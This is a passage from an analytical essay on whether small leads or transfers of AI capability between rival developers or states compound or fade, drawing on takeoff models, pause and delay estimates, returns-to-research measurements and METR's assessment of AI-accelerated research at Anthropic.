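Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the research group AI Futures Project, mixed up two of these measures in 2019 and then published a correction. He had argued that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage in a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead had been enough during the Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Leads of that length are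 fairly common, and he expected a project could keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

He came to think that the last step was wrong. A project that keeps its discoveries secret can easily build up more ideas that its competitors lack. But when everyone is finding ideas ten times as fast, staying a year ahead takes ten times as many secret ideas.

He illustrated this with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The cars stand for two projects that keep all their ideas secret and progress in proportion to the ideas they have (m = 1). The leader's surplus of ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same.

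Kokotajlo then supposed that only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own work and the other 90% are public. The public ideas act like a strong wind that pushes both cars and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

Suppose two projects each gain 10 ideas a month and the leader has 30 that the follower lacks, a lead of three months. Progress then speeds up tenfold, and the leader gains 100 ideas a month, of which 90 are public. The follower gets the same 90 and finds 9 of its own. After a year the leader is 42 ideas ahead instead of 30, but the follower now gains 99 a month and can make up the difference in about 13 days. To stay three months ahead, the leader would have needed about 300 ideas that the follower lacked.

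Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. But he still thought a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing around 30% of the strategically relevant research when a takeoff of several years began.

Burtsev's equations for several linked developers lead to the same result. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and improvements arriving from the other add 0.4. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so a gain that both share keeps growing. A gap between them still closes because each laboratory's gains also help the other, which gives the gap a reproduction number of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, well below 1. A model handed to one laboratory would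 then speed up both and, in the long run, hardly alter which was ahead.

American and Chinese developers already share some of their progress, which mainly helps the Chinese developers, who are behind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Tolerating theft therefore differs from handing over one old model. A single transfer moves the rival forward once, and under a common growth law it shortens the time lead by a fixed amount. Continued access lets the rival draw on each new advance, so the time lead can keep shrinking after the original decision.

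### What six weeks of delay bought

These calculations treat capability as a single quantity that a transfer or a delay changes directly. In practice, a state or company changes only one part of the research process, and the effect on the time lead can be much smaller than the calendar time involved.

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their usual lead over Chinese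 models at no more than 6 to 12 months.

The AI Futures Project forecast a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in the group's model the 42-day delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than a tenth of the original delay. The group thought this estimate was slightly too low.

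The main reason is that Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. During the six weeks, its staff and existing AI systems can keep looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". The new model starts training late but should be better than it would have been in November.

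Working without the new model also slows the researchers only a little if the old one is nearly as good. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives this as the reason a related measure, a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model in its own research, causes less delay than its supporters hope. Meanwhile, Anthropic's competitors had not stopped. When several companies are within a few months of one another, a pause at one may do little to change when the first reaches a given capability.

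A two-week wait applied to every new model causes a longer delay than a single six-week wait, because it slows each turn of the research feedback loop. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait for each model throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock, using the AI Futures Project's model, found that the same wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days.

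Restricting the resources that go into research has an even greater effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that capping the share of computing power used for capabilities research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The paper argues that any measure that slows AI must either reduce an input, such as computing power or labour, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently.

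All these figures come from one forecasting group's assumptions about takeoff and are very uncertain, but they suggest how to value a concession. A rival that receives a model six weeks early may save only a few days if it already has one almost as good, and considerably more if the model is far ahead of its own. A promise to supply every new model would have the opposite effect of the repeated waiting period, saving the rival time at each step.

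### Which lead power follows

Whether a few days or months are worth fighting over depends on how capability turns into power. If x in Fearon's power function is a side's share of the two sides' combined capability, power depends on the ratio lead. In the example with the 10% head start, the leader's share is 52% at the beginning, 55% after 12 months, 61% after 18 and 92% after 21.6. If p(x) = x, the leader's chance of winning a war equals its share. A transfer that hardly changes the odds today could then decide a war less than two years later.

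If power follows the time lead, the odds in that example never change, because the two-month lead stays the same length. This assumption is more accurate for anything that people cannot speed up. Suppose the leader uses its AI from month 21.6 to design a missile defence that takes three years to build. The follower will have AI of the same quality by month 23.8, long before the defence is ready, and can start on a response. An 11-to-1 advantage matters far more in a contest that AI systems can finish within those nine weeks, such as breaking into a network and stopping the other side from repairing it.

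The ratio also depends on what A measures. If A is efficiency, a ratio of 11 means the leader can run 11 times as many AI workers of a given quality on the same computers. The same two systems might be only a few points apart on a test of scientific reasoning. The time lead doesn't depend on the scale, because the follower reaches the leader's present level on the same date regardless. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. He conceded that it might, and said a model built that way would probably be better than his.

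Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the most important American advantage over China is the ratio of their AI computing power, which Parrack estimates at about nine to one. Parrack puts the American lead in research at only a few months, and theft or distillation could wipe out much of it overnight. But even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy or armed forces.

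Laboratories with different amounts of computing power also improve at different speeds. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the two started level and shared nothing, the Chinese laboratory would need almost 23 months to get where the American one was after 12, a lag of nearly 11 months. On these figures, the United States could use its advantage in computing power to rebuild a lead it lost by giving away a model, unless it had given away enough chips to lose that advantage.

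## Whether the growth of a small advantage has a limit

In the example of the 10% head start, the leader reaches its vertical asymptote after 21.8 months, when the follower has grown only elevenfold. The ratio between them grows without limit as the leader approaches that point. A head start of 0.1% would have the same effect, because the leader would still reach its asymptote about 17 hours before the follower. If AI progress followed such a curve, no transfer would be small enough to be safe. But the ratio grows without limit only because the curve has an asymptote, and a process can accelerate for a very long time without one.

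### Acceleration without an asymptote

In that example the follower's capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, so infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. Ord gives the general condition for dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to climb from A₀ through every higher level is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

The curve has a vertical asymptote if this total is finite and f(A) stays above zero for every A from the starting level upward. For the power law, this happens whenever the growth exponent m is above 1.

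Doubling times can keep shrinking without capability becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord's main counterexample is growth at a rate proportional to A log A, where A is capability. Suppose capability takes 12 months to rise from 2 to 4 under this law. The next three doublings take about 7, 5 and 4 months. Later doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time has no limit, and a thousand doublings would take about ten years. This growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of capability grows exponentially.

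A head start still grows quickly under this law. If the follower begins at 2 and the leader at 2.2, they reach about 1,080 and 2,830 after 40 months, a ratio of 2.6. After 80 months the ratio is about 16,000. The ratio never becomes infinite, and a small enough head start would still be small after 80 months.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number. Ord considers this a narrow possibility in continuous models, because slightly stronger or weaker feedback would produce a different kind of growth.

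Measurements could not show which kind of growth is under way, because the condition depends on f(A) at every higher level, including levels nobody has reached. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would have no asymptote if the pattern continued, even though it looks explosive.

An asymptote might also be a poor indicator of power. If A is the average time an AI system works between mistakes, it becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. By this measure, a leader that never fails is infinitely far ahead of a follower that fails once in a thousand tasks, although the two may be almost equally useful.

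### The time each generation takes

A differential equation models every gain as speeding up research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test an improved system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If it is six months, only four cycles fit into two years, and the total gain from four finite improvements is finite.

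Let T_n be the length of the nth turn and ΔA_n the capability it adds. Ord proved that capability reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if both of these hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds of self-improvement fit into that time and their total gain has no upper bound. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would fit into two years, but rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not fit into any finite time, although they also shrink towards zero. Even enormous gains per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly, whereas one unit of capability per round is enough if they shorten fast enough.

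The 10% head start looks different once each generation takes six months. The continuous version used dA/dt = A²/24 per month. Six months at a generation's starting pace therefore adds 0.25A², which gives

A_next = A(1 + 0.25A)

| Month | Follower | Leader | Ratio lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 1.64 | 1.89 | 1.15 |
| 24 | 3.65 | 4.74 | 1.30 |
| 36 | 19.2 | 37.2 | 1.94 |
| 42 | 111 | 382 | 3.4 |
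| 48 | 3,202 | 36,917 | 11.5 |
| 54 | 2.6 million | 341 million | 133 |

At month 24, when both continuous curves have already diverged to infinity, the leader is only 1.3 times as capable as the follower. By month 48 the ratio is 11.5, and from then on it roughly squares with every generation, so it grows without limit, though it is finite on any given date.

Smaller concessions now have smaller effects. A head start of 0.1% grows to about 2.3% by month 48, and a head start of 0.01% to about 0.23%. A government could therefore keep the effect on a given date within any limit it chose by making the transfer small enough. For larger transfers, the effect is finite but can still be large. Large ratios also arrive sooner when generations are shorter. With three-month generations, the ratio is 1.5 after 24 months and 26 after 36.

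In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a continuous model in which improvements affect research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the asymptote and leaves doubly exponential growth. In the long run, the logarithm of capability grows by a factor of r, the returns to research, during each delay. With a one-month delay and r at about 1.4, the value they use for illustration, the logarithm would grow about fiftyfold in a year. If the logarithm of the ratio between two capabilities grew by the same factor, a ratio of 1.1 would become more than 100.

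### How short a generation can become

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that improve AI take from decades, for new chip-making machinery, to seconds, for changes to the software through which a model uses tools. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same.

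Training time is an obvious obstacle. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that training runs can take three months or more. Developers could avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same capability with less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far such workarounds could go. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a larger gain in one generation may not shorten the next, and that the resources needed to check improvements may rise.

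If generation time stops falling and each generation then improves capability by the same percentage, capability will settle into fast exponential growth. Ord finds this plausible. Amplification is the later growth rate divided by today's, so it would then have a firm limit. Suppose AI capability grows by 5% a month now and automated research eventually raises that to a steady 50%. A 1% gain today would become a 10% gain and stay there, however far capability rises. This limit doesn't apply to the six-month example because each generation there brings a larger percentage improvement than the one before.

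Growth may also level off because research is hard to divide among an unlimited number of workers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that today's tools limit how much research effort anyone can use productively at once. Some experiments have steps that must be done in order, and a million AI researchers would need to avoid repeating each other's work. The usual forecasts of an explosion still hold if the ability to divide and coordinate research improves fast enough, but with slower improvement, automation could raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell still expects a technological explosion but thinks the case for predicting its timing is incomplete.

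Luck could matter as much as a small head start. In a separate model without the delay, Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random moments, more often as capability rises. This makes the date of the asymptote uncertain, and the uncertainty remains the same fraction of the time left as the date approaches. Applying their formulas to the 24-month example, with improvements of 10% each, gives a standard deviation of about five months, compared with the leader's advantage of 2.2 months. If the two sides' luck were independent, the follower would have more than one chance in three of arriving first, so a small transfer would change the odds of the race without deciding it.

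### When progress gets harder

Ord's theorem leaves open how much each generation gains. In Burtsev's model, the answer depends on the reproduction number, which has to be above 1 for a small gain to amplify:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly a rise in capability could increase research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that gets through the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. (R is a different quantity from r, the returns to research.)

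The length of a development cycle limits how fast a small gain can grow, because the gain can multiply by at most a factor R per cycle, however much money or staff a laboratory has. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a 1% gain can become at most 2.25% after a year. Spending more brings growth closer to that limit, but exceeding it requires a shorter cycle or a higher R.

Burtsev then supposes that a given approach to AI research has an effective frontier, X, beyond which it cannot go. If capability is x, the difficulty term is

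σ = β/(X − x)

where β sets how sharply progress hardens. With β = 2 and X = 1, σ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier and 20 when nine tenths of the distance is behind. Unless the feedback also grows without limit, R must fall below 1 before capability reaches the frontier. A new architecture or scientific idea could push the frontier outwards and start another amplifying phase, so the end of one phase need not be the end of rapid progress.

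Burtsev ran four scenarios that differ only in the strength of feedback, *a*. Burtsev calls the lower threshold, halfway to the frontier, artificial general intelligence, and the upper one, 80% of the way there, superintelligence. The table also includes Burtsev's baseline with no feedback.

| Scenario | Feedback a | Years to lower threshold | Years to upper threshold | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
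| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

As Burtsev says, these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev had no direct measurements of a or β, and chose the baseline so that the lower threshold would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. The differences between the rows are more informative than any of the dates. Compared with no feedback, the strongest feedback brings the lower threshold forward by 19.5 years and shortens the interval between the thresholds from 72 years to less than six months.

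In the weak scenario, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls below 1 again after 30% of the distance to the frontier. Gains amplify only slightly and temporarily, before the system reaches either threshold. The system keeps these gains when research later becomes harder, so it still passes the lower threshold about 8 years earlier than the smooth-scaling system and the upper one about 49 years earlier.

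Those gaps come from a permanent difference in feedback strength, which a single transfer of an old model might not create. If two states have the same feedback, the receiver's percentage gain from one transfer can grow while R is above 1, but it shrinks near the frontier as progress slows. The receiver still keeps the time it saved, and those months or years may matter greatly if it uses them to gain something it can keep after the other side catches up.

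### Physical limits

A ceiling on capability also keeps the ratio between leader and follower from becoming infinite, and makes the lead temporary. If both sides' progress in the continuous example stops abruptly at 1,000 times the follower's starting level, the leader with the 10% head start reaches that ceiling when the follower is at about 11 times its starting level, so the ratio peaks at about 92. The follower reaches the ceiling 2.2 months later. With a head start of 0.1%, the ratio peaks at only 2 and the lead disappears within a day.

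The limit may be very far away. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) roughly estimates that better software could still increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 17. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with how efficiently software uses it. The estimate starts from the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning, then adds a wide allowance for data and algorithms better than the brain's.

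Hardware has firmer limits, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues estimated that ordinary chips could become about a million times as energy-efficient before approaching this limit, but only about 200 times as efficient within the current technology. Chip production might grow by another factor of 100,000 using solar energy collected on Earth.

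Over 13 factors of ten of growth, the amplification formula would turn a gain of 0.001% into one of about 0.4% at m = 1.2. At m = 1.5, the same initial gain would grow too large for the formula to remain accurate. A limit set by physics therefore keeps the effect finite, but the effect could still be large. Other obstacles could stop progress much earlier. Ord lists a lack of suitable training data, the limits of neural networks as a design, and flaws in the system that begins the process.

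Limits on power and equipment constrain the speed of progress as well as its final level. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, proved that finite power, cooling and bandwidth prevent capability from becoming infinite in a finite time if the pace of improvement rises no faster than in proportion to capability. In the same framework, software improvements with stronger returns can still produce such growth on a fixed stock of computers. A cap on electricity alone therefore does not rule it out, although a minimum time to develop each generation of AI would.

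The time it takes to build more compute can also delay a software explosion, long before physical limits do. In an extension of the weak scenario, Burtsev assumed that the upper threshold needs 100 times as much compute as the lower one and that supply grows by about 28% a year. If supply at the lower threshold is twice what that threshold needs, it runs short before the upper one is reached, and the interval between the two lengthens from about 12 years to nearly 16. If supply is eight times what the lower threshold needs, construction causes no delay.

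Two states may face different limits on how capable their AI can become. Even if both eventually have the best possible software, the one with more chips keeps its advantage as long as it has more chips. Giving the weaker state chips would raise its limit, whereas giving it a model would help it reach its existing limit sooner.

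## Evidence on how strongly AI research feeds back on itself

Several researchers have tried to measure whether AI research feeds back on itself strongly enough for a small transfer of capability to compound rather than fade. Most of their central estimates are fairly close to the threshold between the two, and the margins of error usually extend well to both sides. By late 2026, one leading laboratory was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI, but a speedup of that size could occur whether transferred capability compounds or fades.

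### The threshold in the research equation

Most of the estimates rest on Jones's research equation:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is again research productivity, not patience, while λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find.

When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research labour L grows in proportion to software efficiency A, so each efficiency gain increases the labour available for further research.

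This loop speeds up if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the input makes AI 2.3 times as efficient, so the AI workforce more than doubles and the next doubling of input takes less time. If r is 0.8, AI becomes only 1.7 times as efficient and the next doubling takes longer. The threshold of r = 1 corresponds to a growth exponent of m = 1.

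Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, using data from periods when people did nearly all the research. If efficiency and research input both doubled every year, r would be 1. Applying such an estimate to automated research assumes that ideas will get harder to find at the same rate for AI systems as they did for people.

### Capability and efficiency

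The equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform at all, and people do the remaining tasks. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform. If AI gets better at a task it could already perform, that counts as a gain in efficiency.

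The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. This puts a ceiling on research, however cheap AI becomes:

ceiling = L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−θ))

L now stands for the human staff, α for capability, and θ for how easily one task can substitute for another, from 0 (not at all) to just under 1. At Tadepalli's central value of θ = 0.61, a laboratory whose AI can do 90% of the tasks could produce at most about 370 times as much research as its staff could alone. Halving the share of tasks that only people can do would raise that maximum almost sixfold.

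A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with compute and human researchers held fixed. In this model it happens only if two conditions both hold:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/[(1 − θ)β] > 1

A now stands for the general level of AI technology. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%.

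If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI gets through its own tasks faster and faster, but the remaining human tasks hold up the research. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can take on more tasks, but the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour across all of them, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

### Estimates from recent progress

Tadepalli measured efficiency growth by averaging four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Half the weight went to an estimate based on the cost of running openly available models on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. The other half went to two estimates for language model training and one for computer vision. On the weighted average, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural logarithms), while staff at frontier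 laboratories grew about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The four estimates disagree widely. The first, 1.17 a year, would give returns of 1.36 if used alone. The lowest, 0.09 a year, would give returns of about 0.1. It covers only training improvements whose benefit does not depend on model size.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributed 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, and estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the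 work that only people could do before. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The 60% figure depends on how much research work consists of long tasks, and the data on long tasks are limited. Only 15 of the 96 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would lower the figure to about 30%. Capability returns would fall to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

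Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of input values from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

The 49% is the share of draws that produced an intelligence explosion, with inputs drawn from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy, and too much about past AI development, to support a precise probability. The result also depends heavily on the speed of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

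The efficiency figure also uses data from different periods. The staff data start in late 2022, while the running-cost data cover only April 2024 to November 2025. More seriously, the model leaves out the compute that laboratories use for experiments. Counting it as a research input would raise the growth of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year and lower the efficiency returns to 0.8. The model also assumes that AI never does every research task, so it cannot describe a fully automated laboratory.

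### What the estimates imply for a concession

Tadepalli lists earlier estimates of r alongside the new one. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models and computer vision in 2025, Davidson and Houlden for computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues for computer chess. Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 without a central value.

Each estimate implies a different amplification, which for a power law is (A_T/A₀)^(m−1). If AI does all the research on fixed compute and λ = 1, then m − 1 equals 1 − 1/r, so the amplification over a hundredfold rise in efficiency is

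100^(1−1/r)

The table applies this formula to each estimate. The results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Estimate | Returns r | Range of r | Amplification | Range of amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.35 | 0.004–16 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 8.7 | 1.35–24 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.6 | 0.18–11 |
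| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 2.2 | 0.001–28 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.39 | 0.02–1.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | – | 1–32 |

At Tadepalli's central estimate, a transfer that makes a rival 1% more efficient today would leave it 1.35% more efficient after hundredfold growth, which would take about five years at the recent pace. The gain would almost disappear at the low end of the range and grow to about 16% at the high end. A government relying on this estimate could not tell whether the transfer was trivial or important.

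Assuming λ = 1 widens the range. The exponent is generally λ(1 − 1/r), so if λ were 0.5, the range would narrow from 0.004–16 to 0.06–4. The threshold would stay at r = 1.

The assumption that AI does all the research matters even more. With a fixed human workforce and the same central r of 1.07, the 1% gain would shrink to about 0.014% instead of growing to 1.35%. Laboratories in late 2026 were between the two cases, depending on how much of the research AI could do.

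### Whether labour can replace experiments

A laboratory with a million AI researchers may still have too few computers to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how much this matters by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. If the elasticity is above 1, more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds back progress.

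Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, and research labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, effective research effort rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it nearly doubles, and adding more researchers could never make it more than double.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how compute per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. In their first version, they assumed that every unit of research compute is equally useful whatever the size of the leading models. The companies bought far more compute per employee as its relative price fell, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. With that elasticity, an explosion would be possible if r is above 1.

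Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that experiments must grow along with the leading models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The relevant input is then the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments, so an explosion on fixed compute would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since even a fixed human workforce would then produce an explosion.

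Neither version is clearly better. The first uses better data, but its estimate changed when Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growth of training runs, which should not have affected it. Calculating the price of compute differently also lowered that estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just under the threshold. The second relies on an especially weak assumption, that research compute was always a third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they based this ratio on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be "badly wrong".

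If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, a government could speed up a rival's research more by conceding chips than by conceding a better model, because the rival may lack the chips to test its ideas.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

One way around a shortage of compute is to choose better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models do this compared with human experts. They define research taste to include choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but they gave participants the problems and measured only the other two skills.

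The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The AI being tested proposes experiments in words, and a separate AI writes the code, runs the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

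Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. A model that is twice as efficient as an expert needs half as many hours of computing to reach the same score. The best models' efficiency relative to the experts had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

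The models began reaching good results much sooner, but the quality of their final results did not accelerate to match. If we ignore how much compute the models used, their scores relative to the experts doubled about every 14.6 months throughout 2023 to 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick, easily checked results, and experiments on one chip may not predict what works in the largest training runs.

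If research taste in real laboratories improves at the same rate, that improvement would weaken the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second model, which assumes that AI gets no better than people at learning from smaller experiments. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This raised the model's probability that improvements in taste alone would produce a singularity from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

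METR's time horizons are a broader measure, because a model has to complete the whole task itself. They measure the length of tasks AI can complete, but not how much those tasks contribute to better AI. The tasks also tend to have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast progress in skills relevant to AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them.

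Models did worse on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This may mean people still do an important part of AI research, although designing evaluations is only one example of such work.

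### How much faster laboratories are working

The most direct evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

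The main published measurement, an index that combines many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

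Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated purpose of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks competitors could use even descriptions of its research.

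In August, Anthropic stated publicly that the speedup from AI was significant but still less than twofold. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the speedup exceeded twofold, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

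A doubling of the overall rate of AI progress implies a much larger boost to researchers, because capability depends on training compute as well as software. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if each had contributed half of past progress and compute kept growing at the old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

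Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of experiments is unchanged, labour productivity has to rise by the square of the speedup, so a two- to threefold speedup requires a four- to ninefold rise. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that the current boost to labour may be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally estimate it at about twelvefold.

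The agreement between these two numbers is weaker support than it seems. Squaring the speedup assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 between labour and compute, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Self-reports are also unreliable. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey on how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how the company framed the questions.

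If METR is right about the role of AI, though, the acceleration is evidence against Whitfill and Wu's most pessimistic estimate. With an elasticity of zero, additional AI labour could not have sped up progress without more experiments. Even then, AI might have helped by choosing better experiments or getting more out of each one, which is the kind of improvement Jaffe and Sherburn measured.

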